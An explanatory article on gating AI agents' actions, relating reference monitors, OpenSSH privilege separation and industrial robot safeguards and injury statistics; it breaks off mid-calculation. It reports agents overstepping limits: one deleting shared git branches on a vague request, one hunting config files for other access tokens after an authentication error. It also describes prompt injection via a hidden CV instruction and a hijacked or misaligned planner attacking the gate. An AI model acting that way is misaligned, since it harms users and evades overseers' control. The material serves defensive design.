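# Separating planning from action as a safety control for AI agents and robots

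## What it means to separate planning from action

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by using tools. Depending on its tools, an agent can edit files, run programs, send email, issue refunds or move a robot arm. Separating planning from action means building the system so that the model cannot do any of these things on its own. The model, here called the *planner*, works out what to do and proposes it. Another component, the *gate*, decides whether the proposal goes ahead. If it does, it passes to an *effector*, which is anything that changes the world outside the model, such as a robot arm, a command line, a payment interface or an email account. The *handoff* is the passing of a proposed action from the planner through the gate to an effector.

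The idea of separating planning from action is older than language models. Factories put fences around robots for a related reason, and designers of shared computers worked out most of the vocabulary in the 1970s and 1980s. The new part is the planner, a language model whose proposals nobody can list in advance.

### How an agent acts

When a language model runs, software converts the input text into tokens (whole numbers that each stand for a piece of text), the model computes more tokens, and software converts those back into text. Engineers call this process *inference*. Inference does not open files or send messages. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, carries out those actions. It reads the model's output, runs the tools and returns the results to the model.

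*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, the name of the current folder and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The "shell" tool, for instance, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model then produces either a message for the user or a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness run a named function with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the contents of a file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of a call. One user request can set off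 hundreds of calls.

A tool call is only data, a short record with a type, a name and a string of arguments. If the harness discarded the record, the call would have no effect on the computer.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude models and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code runs most tools, and Anthropic's servers run a few, such as web search. Every call to a tool run by the developer's code passes through that code before it takes effect, so the developer can put a gate there. When Anthropic's servers run the tool, the operation has usually finished before the developer's program receives any record of it. The developer can still decide whether to enable the tool, but a gate on individual calls would have to be on Anthropic's side.

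In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, points out that agents achieve their goals through side effects, such as a changed file, a payment or a 3D print, and that inference by itself has none. Brooker concludes that control belongs in a deterministic layer outside the agent, which limits the tools it can call and what it can do with them. People want agents because they are flexible, and Brooker argues that constraining what the model can think reduces that flexibility and is hard to back with strong guarantees. A message to the user leaves the system without any tool call, and Brooker treats what agents say as a separate concern.

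### One request, from prompt to deletion

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small accident, adapted from the company's internal incident log, that shows where a gate could be placed. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in git, a system many programmers use to keep versions of their code. Branches can exist on the programmer's own machine and on a shared server, called the "remote". freeCodeCamp's *How to delete a git branch both locally and remotely* explains that `git branch -d` removes a local branch, while `git push` with the `--delete` option removes one on the server. The agent chose to delete branches on the server.

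1. The harness puts the request into a prompt together with the list of tools. A first gate could stand here, in the choice of tools. An agent with no way to reach the network could not have touched the shared branches.
2. The model emits a call that lists the remote branches. The harness runs it and returns the names. So far nothing has changed.
3. The model selects names by matching a pattern and emits a second call, the deletion. At this moment the deletion is still a line of text, and a gate in the harness can stop it before it runs. Anthropic puts its own gate at this point.
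4. The harness runs the command, and git sends a delete request to the server. If the agent works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach, the sandbox's boundary offers another place to refuse.
5. The server receives the request. Simplified Guide lists push permission among the things a user needs for this step, so the server can act as a gate too. If it accepts, it removes the shared branch name, and no gate has anything left to stop.

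The information available to a gate depends on which of these places it is in. The server receives a well-formed request from an account with permission. A gate in the harness also has access to what the user typed, and Anthropic's reasons for blocking this deletion depend on that: the user's request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user might have meant only the local branches. A gate's location also determines which tools it covers. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and other tools must enforce their own limits.

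A refusal does not have to end the loop. In Anthropic's design, the model receives the refusal as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

### Where the idea comes from

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Some of them would write and run their own programs on it. Guards and locked doors don't stop a hostile user who has a legitimate account, so Anderson's panel assumed some users would be malicious and looked for a mechanism that would keep the system secure despite them.

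The panel settled on the *reference monitor*. It checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user or program may do. The list amounts to a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in each cell. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the user's program can alter is worthless.
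- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the test to a mainframe of the period, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work for a user, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to pass the test. Anderson also did not think that hiring people to attack a system could replace analysis. Such a team can find flaws, but if it finds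 none, the system's security is still unknown.

A monitor that checks every request can still allow harm if the program making the request has more authority than the task requires. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

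The operating system's check had worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both the user who started it and the staff who installed it, but it could not specify which authority it was using for a particular write. Hardy's remedy is the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot give the compiler one.

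An AI agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its owner's access rights is in much the same position as the compiler in the classic confused deputy problem. David C makes this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and calls language models "inherently confusable". A database engine can keep instructions apart from data, but a language model receives both in one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. David C concludes that designers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a model, and that they should do this mainly by setting deterministic limits on what the system can do.

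The closest ancestor of the planner and gate is OpenSSH, software for logging in to a computer over the internet. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) starts from the rule of *least privilege*: every program and user should hold only the privileges that the job requires. OpenSSH broke that rule. It needed superuser powers throughout a connection, for example to create terminals, so a single exploitable bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The paper splits OpenSSH into two processes. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and sends requests for privileged operations to a privileged *monitor*. The monitor carries out a request and returns the result if the rules permit it at that stage of the login; otherwise, the monitor shuts down. The unprivileged process can request a digital signature, for example, but never receives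 the signing key. An attacker who takes over this process can request privileged operations but can't perform them directly. The OpenSSH developers later made the split mandatory.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this design to AI agents as a general rule. The part that reasons must be unable to execute, the part that executes must not reason, and an independent validator stands between them. The analogy is good, but it makes the agent case look easier than it is. The OpenSSH monitor handles only a short list of request types that its programmers wrote down, while a coding agent's shell tool accepts any command, so its validator has to judge requests that nobody foresaw.

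Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service with a similar design, which separates the "brain" (the model and its harness) from the "hands" (sandboxes and tools). The change was partly for reliability, because a crash lost the whole session when everything shared one container, and partly for security. In the old design, code that Claude wrote ran alongside the access tokens, so an attacker could obtain them just by getting the model to read its own environment. In the new design, the tokens are out of the agent's reach, but git can still use them to push to the server, just as OpenSSH's signing key can be used by a process that doesn't hold it. This would not have saved the branches in the example, because deleting a remote branch is a push, which the new design still allows.

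### Why a planner proposes something harmful

Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions. The first is overeagerness, where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further in pursuing it than the user would approve. One agent in the incident log hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens without asking. The second is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, as when an agent treats a shared resource as a test copy. The branch deletion has elements of both, since the agent misread a vague instruction and then acted on its reading without checking.

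The third cause is *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in content the agent reads divert it from its user's task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve them for interview. The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, though it tests every model for it before release.

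A gate that blocks an action does so whatever led the planner to propose it, but the cause affects how the planner responds. A planner that has made a mistake has no reason to resist a refusal, while one that an attacker has hijacked, or that has its own goal, may attack the gate or look for another way to take the action. Anthropic tuned its gate for overeagerness and honest mistakes because those were the cases it had on record. Fokou instead treats the planner as fully compromised from the start, much as Anderson treated the user.

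### Five conditions for containment

Separation would contain the harm from all four causes if five conditions held.

1. Harm needs an effector. A planner whose proposals nobody and nothing carries out does no damage.
2. Every effector lies behind the gate. No tool, network connection or stored password gives the planner a way round. This is Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor.
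3. The gate can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Anderson's monitor could look the answer up, because an outside authority had already decided who might do what. A gate for an agent often has to work it out from the proposal and whatever else it can see.
4. The planner cannot alter the gate, whether by changing its code, its rules or the information on which it decides. Anderson's word for this was tamper-proof.
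5. People leave the gate in place. They do not switch it off, grant permissions so broad that it never refuses, or approve whatever it puts in front of them.

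## Fences and interlocks around industrial robots

Factories have kept industrial robots away from people for about half a century, and their accident records are detailed enough to show where that separation fails. The layout differs slightly from the one around an AI agent because the fence stands between the effector and the people it could hurt, so the robot can carry out every motion in its program as long as nobody is within reach. The safety circuit wired to the fence corresponds to a gate. It stops the arm when someone opens the door, whatever the program has commanded.

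The planner is also far simpler than a language model. In a conventional robot, it is a stored sequence of positions and commands that a technician taught the arm in advance. It doesn't process email or other messages from strangers, and it cannot tamper with the fence. Factories are therefore an easy test for separation. Failures there mostly involve people crossing the boundary or switching it off.

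### How robots came to be fenced

The industrial use of robots began with the Unimate, a programmable arm that could handle parts weighing up to 500 pounds. Its makers showed it to the public in 1961, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide by the American National Standards Institute. General Motors used it in a die-casting plant, where machines force molten metal into moulds.

The first known death caused by an industrial robot was in 1979. Robert Williams, aged 25, helped run an automated storage system at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched castings from a five-storey rack. On January 25 the system was giving wrong inventory readings, so Williams climbed to the third level to get parts by hand. A cart struck him from behind and killed him. The machinery kept running, and colleagues found his body half an hour later. Judge Sullivan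 of the Michigan Court of Appeals dated the accident to January 26 and wrote that Williams had gone in to investigate a malfunction.

According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. A jury awarded them $10 million against the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. Litton then tried to recover its costs from Ford, arguing that Ford had let Williams onto the rack without locking out the machine (shutting off its power and securing the switch).

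Kenji Urada's death two years later is more instructive, because his employer had installed a safeguard. Urada was a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, and on July 4, 1981, he was checking a faulty robot. Opening the barrier around it would have cut the power, but Urada jumped over the barrier, so the interlock was not triggered. He apparently started the robot by accident, and its arm pinned him against a neighbouring machine. His colleagues did not know how to stop it. The safeguard did not meet a requirement that Anderson had set out for computers nine years earlier, that the system must always invoke the check. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two.

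Regulators reacted fairly quickly. By 1982, according to the newspaper article *Beware of robots!*, Britain's safety authority and its machine-tool trade were working on guidelines for factory robots. In 1983, Japan amended its safety ordinance to take account of industrial robots and classed some kinds of work as dangerous or harmful, according to *Labor Law*, a survey in the *Waseda Bulletin of Comparative Law*.

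In the United States, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated its first robot death in 1984. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* describes a 34-year-old die-cast operator who worked beside a Unimate robot. The robot took a casting out of one machine, dipped it in a tank and fed it into a press, in a cycle of 27 steps that lasted about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood around part of the area, with gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends. The operator climbed the rail or walked through a gap, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air gun. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel post, stalled, and kept pressing on his chest. A nearby worker went to check after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. The workers who tried to free the operator gave up on the first hand-held controller and had to fetch another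 from a different robot, and he died five days later.

The post that the robot crushed a man against was also a safety measure. Designers put such posts in place to stop the arm if its control system failed.

NIOSH concluded that the victim's behaviour may have been the major factor. He had finished a week's training on the robot only three weeks before, and the course had covered this danger. Colleagues had seen him inside before and had warned him. The following year, the International Labour Organization attributed most robot accidents to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. But the facts of this case are also a reason not to rely on training. The operator had fifteen years in the trade and had just been trained, and he went in anyway. The employer afterwards closed the gaps with a chain-link fence.

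NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984) began its advice with the equipment. It recommended physical barriers with interlocked gates, and light curtains, motion sensors or floor sensors behind them to stop the robot if someone crossed the barrier without using the gate. It also recommended diagnostic instruments that workers could read from outside, so that fewer of them would have to go in.

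The American robot industry issued its first safety standard, R15.06, in 1986, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) followed with ISO 10218 in 1992. R15.06-2012 is the US adoption of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, the manual that inspectors at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) use. One part of the standard is for the robot's manufacturer and the other is for the *integrator*, the company that builds the robot into a production line. These two companies have most of the duty to provide safeguards, and the employer's rules and training come last. ISO replaced both parts in early 2025, and the corresponding American standard is R15.06-2025.

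### What stops the arm

A *fixed guard* is a fence or panel that a worker needs tools to remove. It suits parts of the boundary that nobody has to cross during normal production. Where people do have to cross, the integrator fits an *interlocked guard*, which is a gate with a switch. Opening the gate breaks a signal, and the safety circuit stops the arm. Closing the gate should not by itself restart the arm. Someone outside has to restart it deliberately, after checking that nobody is still inside.

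A *light curtain* is a row of parallel light beams across an opening, often one that parts regularly pass through. If anything interrupts a beam, the machine stops. Designers can *mute* the curtain, or switch it off for part of the robot's cycle. Floor mats and laser scanners also stop the machine when they detect something, but they cover an area.

Other devices restrict the robot's movement rather than the person's. A *limiting device* stops all motion when the arm reaches the edge of a permitted space, which is usually smaller than the arm's full reach. It can be a steel block or a boundary that the safety system monitors in software. OSHA defines a limiting device as independent of both the control program and the application program, which contains the robot's task.

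The stop is independent because the arm can move in ways workers don't expect. Application programs are complex, and some of their movements happen only rarely. One program can call another that runs at a different speed or in a different part of the space, and users rewrite programs whenever the product changes. Software errors and electrical interference can also cause movements that aren't in any program. A stop that depended on the faulty software could fail when a worker needed it. The safety-related parts of the control system must therefore meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest. Designers commonly give them two channels so that a single fault does not disable the stop.

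A conventional interlock comes close to Anderson's reference monitor. It is small enough to test completely because it only has to detect whether the fence's gate is open. It doesn't interpret the robot's program or predict where the arm will go next. The gate on an AI agent can't be this simple when the agent has to work on the same files it might damage. An integrator can keep people out of a robot's workspace for most of the day, but a company can't withhold its data from an agent that needs the data to be useful.

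Safety circuits are more complex in modern robots, where many of the limits on speed, position and force are settings in a safety controller. OSHA notes that the interlocking logic and the robot program may also change the restricted space while the robot works. Unlike a fence, a speed limit is visible to an inspector only on a configuration screen. OSHA suggests recording a checksum, a short number computed from the safety settings, because a changed checksum shows that someone has changed a setting since the last inspection.

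The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 deals with this shift in two ways. First, it makes explicit the requirements for safety functions, many of which the old text only implied, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). A safety function is a control system task that someone's protection depends on, such as stopping when a gate opens or holding the arm below a set speed. An integrator who has to infer which functions count may build one of them only to the standard of ordinary production software. Second, the new text sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements.

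The other change adds cybersecurity requirements, which apply as far as security affects the robot's safety. When the boundary is a number in a controller rather than a steel stop, anyone who can reach the controller over a network may be able to change it, so Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof applies to the boundary too.

### Working beside a live robot

A technician who teaches a robot its task often has to stand next to it while it moves. The fence can't protect the technician there, so the standards set other limits. The technician puts the robot into manual mode, which limits its speed to 250 mm (10 inches) per second. Even if the arm took half a second to stop from that speed, it would travel at most 125 mm.

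The technician also holds an *enabling device*, usually part of the hand-held controller called a teach pendant. The robot moves only while the technician keeps the device in the middle of its three positions. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the motion, because a frightened person may do either. Nobody at another panel can start or override the motion in the meantime, a principle that OSHA calls single point of control.

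The operating mode needs protection against unintended changes, since a robot that returned to automatic with a person beside it would come up to full speed. According to ANSI, the 2025 edition provides for a selector that locks in each position, such as a switch with a removable key, or an equivalent such as an access code. While a technician holds the key, nobody else can change the mode.

### How far away a light curtain has to stand

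A light curtain does not hold anyone back. It protects a person only if the machine stops before the person gets to it, so the curtain has to stand some distance away. The standard for that distance is ISO 13855. Engineers know its rule in this form:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance in millimetres between the curtain and the danger zone. K is the speed at which a body or hand approaches, in millimetres per second. T is the time from when a beam is interrupted until the dangerous motion stops, including the reaction time of the curtain and the controls. C is an allowance for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it detects them.

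Take a robot with a T of 0.5 seconds and a curtain with a resolution of 30 mm, which means that it reliably detects anything at least 30 mm thick. A finger is thinner than that and can pass between the beams before the hand behind it interrupts one. For curtains this fine, the 2010 edition of the standard sets C at eight times the resolution less 14 mm:

C = 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm

The designer first tries a K of 2000 mm/s, the speed of a moving hand, and gets 1128 mm. Because that is more than 500 mm, the rule then allows walking speed, 1600 mm/s:

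S = 1600 × 0.5 + 128 = 928 mm

The curtain must therefore stand at least 928 mm from the nearest point where the robot could hurt someone. Most of that distance comes from the stopping time. If worn brakes added a tenth of a second, the minimum would grow by 160 mm, and a curtain installed at the old minimum would be too close. This is why OSHA wants employers to recheck stopping performance periodically.

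The letter C is older notation. ISO (2024), the third edition of ISO 13855, uses DDS for the reaching distance associated with a protective device. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by the German safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the current formula as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where Z stands for supplemental distances that depend on the application. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, still gives the standard's walking speed as 1600 mm/s. With a DDS of 128 mm, the distance in the example is 928 mm plus Z, so a designer who used the old formula would leave out Z and could put the curtain too close.

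The new edition also covers danger points that move, such as an arm that travels towards the person while it brakes. Pilz notes that the calculation now has to include that movement. The edition adds methods for mobile machines, which may meet people coming from any direction. According to *safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024), from the British standards body BSI, the standard does not cover someone who runs, jumps or falls towards the machine. A worker who trips through the curtain may therefore reach the arm before it has stopped.

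A safeguard that reacts to a danger already under way must act before the harm occurs. This works for robot arms because a person needs about half a second to cover the last metre, which gives the arm time to stop. A server can delete a branch faster than any monitor could notice and reverse the deletion, so a gate for an agent generally has to allow or block a command before it runs.

### What the injury records contain

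Robots rarely kill people. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, an article for the robot industry's trade association, counted 37 robot accidents in OSHA's incident reports over 30 years, 27 of them fatal, and compared them with 4,585 workplace deaths of all kinds in 2013 alone. This comparison does not give the risk for people who work near industrial robots, because most workers never go near one.

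*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) uses a fuller record, the national Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. In a second reading, Layne recorded the kind of robot, whether it was moving under its own power, and whether anyone was doing maintenance on it.

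The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the victim. Maintenance was in progress in 24 cases (59%). The descriptions specified the kind of maintenance in 17 of those, and in 12 of the 17 it was unjamming the machine, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These tasks interrupt production briefly, and the worker expects to have the line running again in minutes.

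Several of the deaths that NIOSH and its state partners investigated fit the pattern. One worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed him. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next cycle. Layne writes that in each case nobody had properly shut down or locked out the robot.

Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. Part of that rise may come from better records, since the census gave its coders much more room for descriptions from 2011 onwards, and the share of cases that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%. The high share is also partly a sign that fences work, because if a fence keeps people out during normal production, the remaining deaths will cluster in the hours when people go in. Total deaths stayed roughly level, at seven to nine in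 each period of five or six years, while worldwide installations of robots grew from about 50,000 a year to 400,000. That suggests the risk per robot fell, although the death counts cover only the United States.

Non-fatal injuries follow a different pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports, which employers file when an accident leads to an amputation, a hospital admission or the loss of an eye. Sanders and colleagues sorted the narratives by task, mechanism and contributing factors. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet.

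The finger amputations suggest a weakness in guarding that a count of deaths would miss. A safeguard can detect a person in a doorway but fail to detect a hand reaching in beside a part. Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. They also ask for more structured narratives, since employers write the reports and decide what to include. The data also omit states that run their own safety agencies, including Michigan, which had as many deaths in Layne's count as any other state.

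Records from Asia are consistent with Layne's. Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) analysed robot accidents in Japan and found that the most common cause was people entering the working area for maintenance and inspection. Korea recorded 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. That is several times the American number of severe accidents, but the two counts use different thresholds, so they are weak evidence of which country's factories are safer.

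### Why the danger is inside the fence

A fence protects workers only by keeping them away from the robot, so a maintenance worker loses that protection on walking through the gate. Safety then depends on the robot staying stopped, and it can be hard to tell whether a stopped robot has no power or is waiting for a signal. As early as 1984, NIOSH wanted trainers to stress this warning: "If the robot is stopped, don't assume that it will remain stopped." In one accident in OSHA's manual, a robot in automatic mode was waiting for a signal from a light sensor when a service worker cleaned the sensor's reflector. The sensor sent its signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. In another accident, someone was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch.

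Locking out the robot would have prevented both accidents, but some jobs can't be done with the power off. A worker trying to find out why a gripper drops every tenth part may have to watch it drop one, but the interlock stops the robot when the gate opens. OSHA also lists time pressure as a source of danger, because a stopped line costs money and both employers and workers want it running again.

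People disable safeguards by bridging the switch, removing the guard, or plugging in a spare actuator (the part that signals to the switch that the gate is shut) while the gate is open. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) was the first large attempt to measure the practice, made for the German accident insurers. The study drew on general estimates from about a thousand safety experts and detailed examinations of some 200 machines. People had bypassed over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines, a share usually quoted as about 37%.

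DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports what the insurers' research institute found when it repeated its survey between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in their companies, 17.2% temporarily for a particular task and 10% permanently. DGUV regards the permanent cases as especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know that the guard no longer works.

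The older study's 37% refers to safeguards on metalworking machines, while the newer study's 27% refers to machines in every sector, so the difference does not establish a decline. For wood and metal companies alone, the recent estimate is 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that the practice had declined over the previous ten years, but the metalworking percentages do not confirm this.

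All the figures in the newer survey are estimates from people who answered a five-minute questionnaire; nobody inspected the machines. Nearly 70% of the respondents were safety professionals, whom the institute recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents may have cared about the subject more than most, and workers have good reason to hide a bridged switch from the safety officer, so the estimates could be too high or too low. The questions also covered machinery in general, not robots in particular. The survey is good enough evidence that defeating safeguards is common, but it is not precise enough to determine whether the true share is 20% or 35%.

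When asked when people most often defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% setting up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. The victims in Layne's study were doing the same kinds of work. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as interlocked gates, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 15% for devices such as light barriers. DGUV attributes the lower figure for light barriers to their getting in the way less. A worker has to open and close a gate every time, whereas a light barrier doesn't interrupt work until somebody crosses it.

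Managers often know about defeated safeguards. Half the respondents (50.7%) reported at least one case in which a superior knew, and only 16.9% could rule it out. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. The estimates for permanently defeated safeguards were 10.9% and 5.7% of machines, respectively. In the tolerant companies, 36.8% of respondents knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard, compared with 17.9% in the others.

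DGUV reads this as evidence that managers have a huge influence, but some of the difference probably has other causes. Small companies tolerate defeated safeguards more, but they also pay less attention to the problem when they buy machines. Safeguards had been defeated on 37.1% of their machines, compared with 23.1% in large companies. A small firm might have both a lenient foreman and a bridged switch on an awkward old press, without the leniency having caused the bridging. Still, a manager who knows that an interlock is disabled and does nothing has in effect approved it.

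EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the survey, reports that tampering with safeguards causes an estimated 10,000 occupational injuries a year, some of them fatal.

### Making the safeguard easier to live with

The oldest answer to the maintenance problem is *lockout*, in which the worker disconnects the machine from every energy source before going in and padlocks the switch so that nobody else can restore the power. American regulations require this for most servicing. Layne recommends complete shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work on conventional robots, along with respect for the guarded area. But lockout relies on the worker to apply it, and many workers won't do so for a jam that takes ten seconds to clear.

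For jobs that need the machine to move, the standards provide for a manual mode with reduced speed and an enabling device. DGUV attributes much of the tampering to manufacturers providing no safe mode for watching a fault, or one that is too restrictive for the job, which gives the operator a reason to bridge the switch and watch in automatic mode. Among respondents, 21.3% had seen manufacturers' own staff defeat safeguards during installation or servicing, and a few reported machines that arrived with the substitute actuators included.

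Better design can give workers fewer reasons to enter the fenced area. NIOSH's diagnostic instruments outside the fence were an early example, and machines that jam less often have the same effect. When DGUV asked what would help, 53.5% of respondents chose safeguards that are harder or less tempting to defeat, 41.5% chose safeguards that are easier to use, and 29.3% chose machines that need less maintenance. The same reasoning applies to any safeguard that interrupts people's work, including the permission prompts that users of coding agents learn to switch off.

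The most popular technical remedy, with 72.4%, was "intelligent" safeguards: cameras that can tell a person from a machine, and controls that detect when someone has defeated a guard. They could let the robot keep running while a part goes through but stop it for a hand. However, a camera system that recognises people is much harder to test completely than a switch on a gate, and it can fail in ways that a switch can't. The designer would give up some of the simplicity that makes an interlock trustworthy to get a safeguard that people leave switched on, which may well be worthwhile given how often people defeat the simple kind.

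Stefan Otto, the machine-safety expert who wrote up the German survey, told EUROGIP that until user-friendly, tamper-proof devices reach every workplace, "superiors are the best protection in this respect". A clear commitment from management ranked second among the remedies, at 66.9%. Engineers have also tried a more radical way to remove the incentive to tamper. They take away the fence, so that people and robots share a workspace, and limit the robot's speed and force instead. However, most of the injury claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* involved robotic arms in such shared workspaces.

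## Collaborative robots and their injury records

In a *collaborative application*, people and a powered robot share a workspace with no fence between them, so the robot's safety functions have to prevent injury. These functions control when the arm can move, how fast and with how much force, regardless of its program's commands.

Industry has used collaborative robots, or "cobots", since about 2010, according to *Collaborative Robotics*, a field study from Quebec (Jocelyn, Burlet-Vienney and colleagues, 2019). These are the usual names, but since 2025 ISO 10218 has applied "collaborative" to the task rather than the robot. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) connects the change with a mistaken belief that a cobot is safe by design. An arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper can cut someone when it holds a blade.

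### Four ways to share a workspace

The European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes four methods, which an integrator can combine.

With *monitored standstill*, the robot stops when a person enters the shared space, and the control system checks that it stays still. The motors keep their power, so the robot can resume work once the person has left. Like an interlocked gate, this prevents the person and the robot from moving at the same time, but it does so without a physical barrier.

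In *hand guiding*, a person steers the arm with a joystick or buttons and has an emergency stop within reach. The robot moves only as the person steers it and stops when they let go. The person does the planning, but limits on speed and position still apply.

*Speed and separation monitoring* lets a person and a robot move at the same time but keeps them apart. Laser scanners, depth cameras or radar measure the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot stops if that distance becomes too short.

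*Power and force limiting* allows contact between the arm and people, but keeps the arm's speed and force low enough that a collision should not injure anyone. Sensors stop the arm when it touches someone.

Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions of ISO 10218 in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that the 2011 edition listed these methods but gave no details for carrying them out. A separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, supplied limits on force, pressure and speed in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated them.

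In most collaborative robot installations, the robot and the person work in separate areas with no fence between them or take turns in a shared one, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *What Are Cobots?* Few installations have a worker and an arm assembling the same part together, as pictured in sales brochures.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) points out that separation monitoring and force limiting both work by capping the robot's speed. If a program commands two metres per second and the limit is lower, the safety controller holds the arm to the limit. The cap doesn't depend on the program's purpose, so it works equally well whether the planner is sound, faulty or hijacked, as long as the planner can't change the settings. Some of an AI agent's tools can be capped in the same way. For example, a payment interface can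 refuse every transfer above a set amount. But file deletion has no magnitude to limit, so a gate must either allow it or block it.

### How far away the person has to be

The rule for separation monitoring extends the light-curtain formula to a robot that may be moving towards the person. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give it from ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

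Sp is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance the system may allow between a person and any dangerous moving part. The other terms are:

- Sh, the distance the person covers before the arm has stopped. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the designer uses the same 1.6 metres per second as for a light curtain, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) explains.
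- Sr, the distance the arm covers before it starts to brake.
- Ss, the distance the arm covers while braking.
- C, the allowance for reach, as in the light-curtain formula.
- Zd and Zr, the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 m in that time. The arm covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.20 m during it. With 0.10 m for C, 0.05 m for Zd and 0.01 m for Zr:

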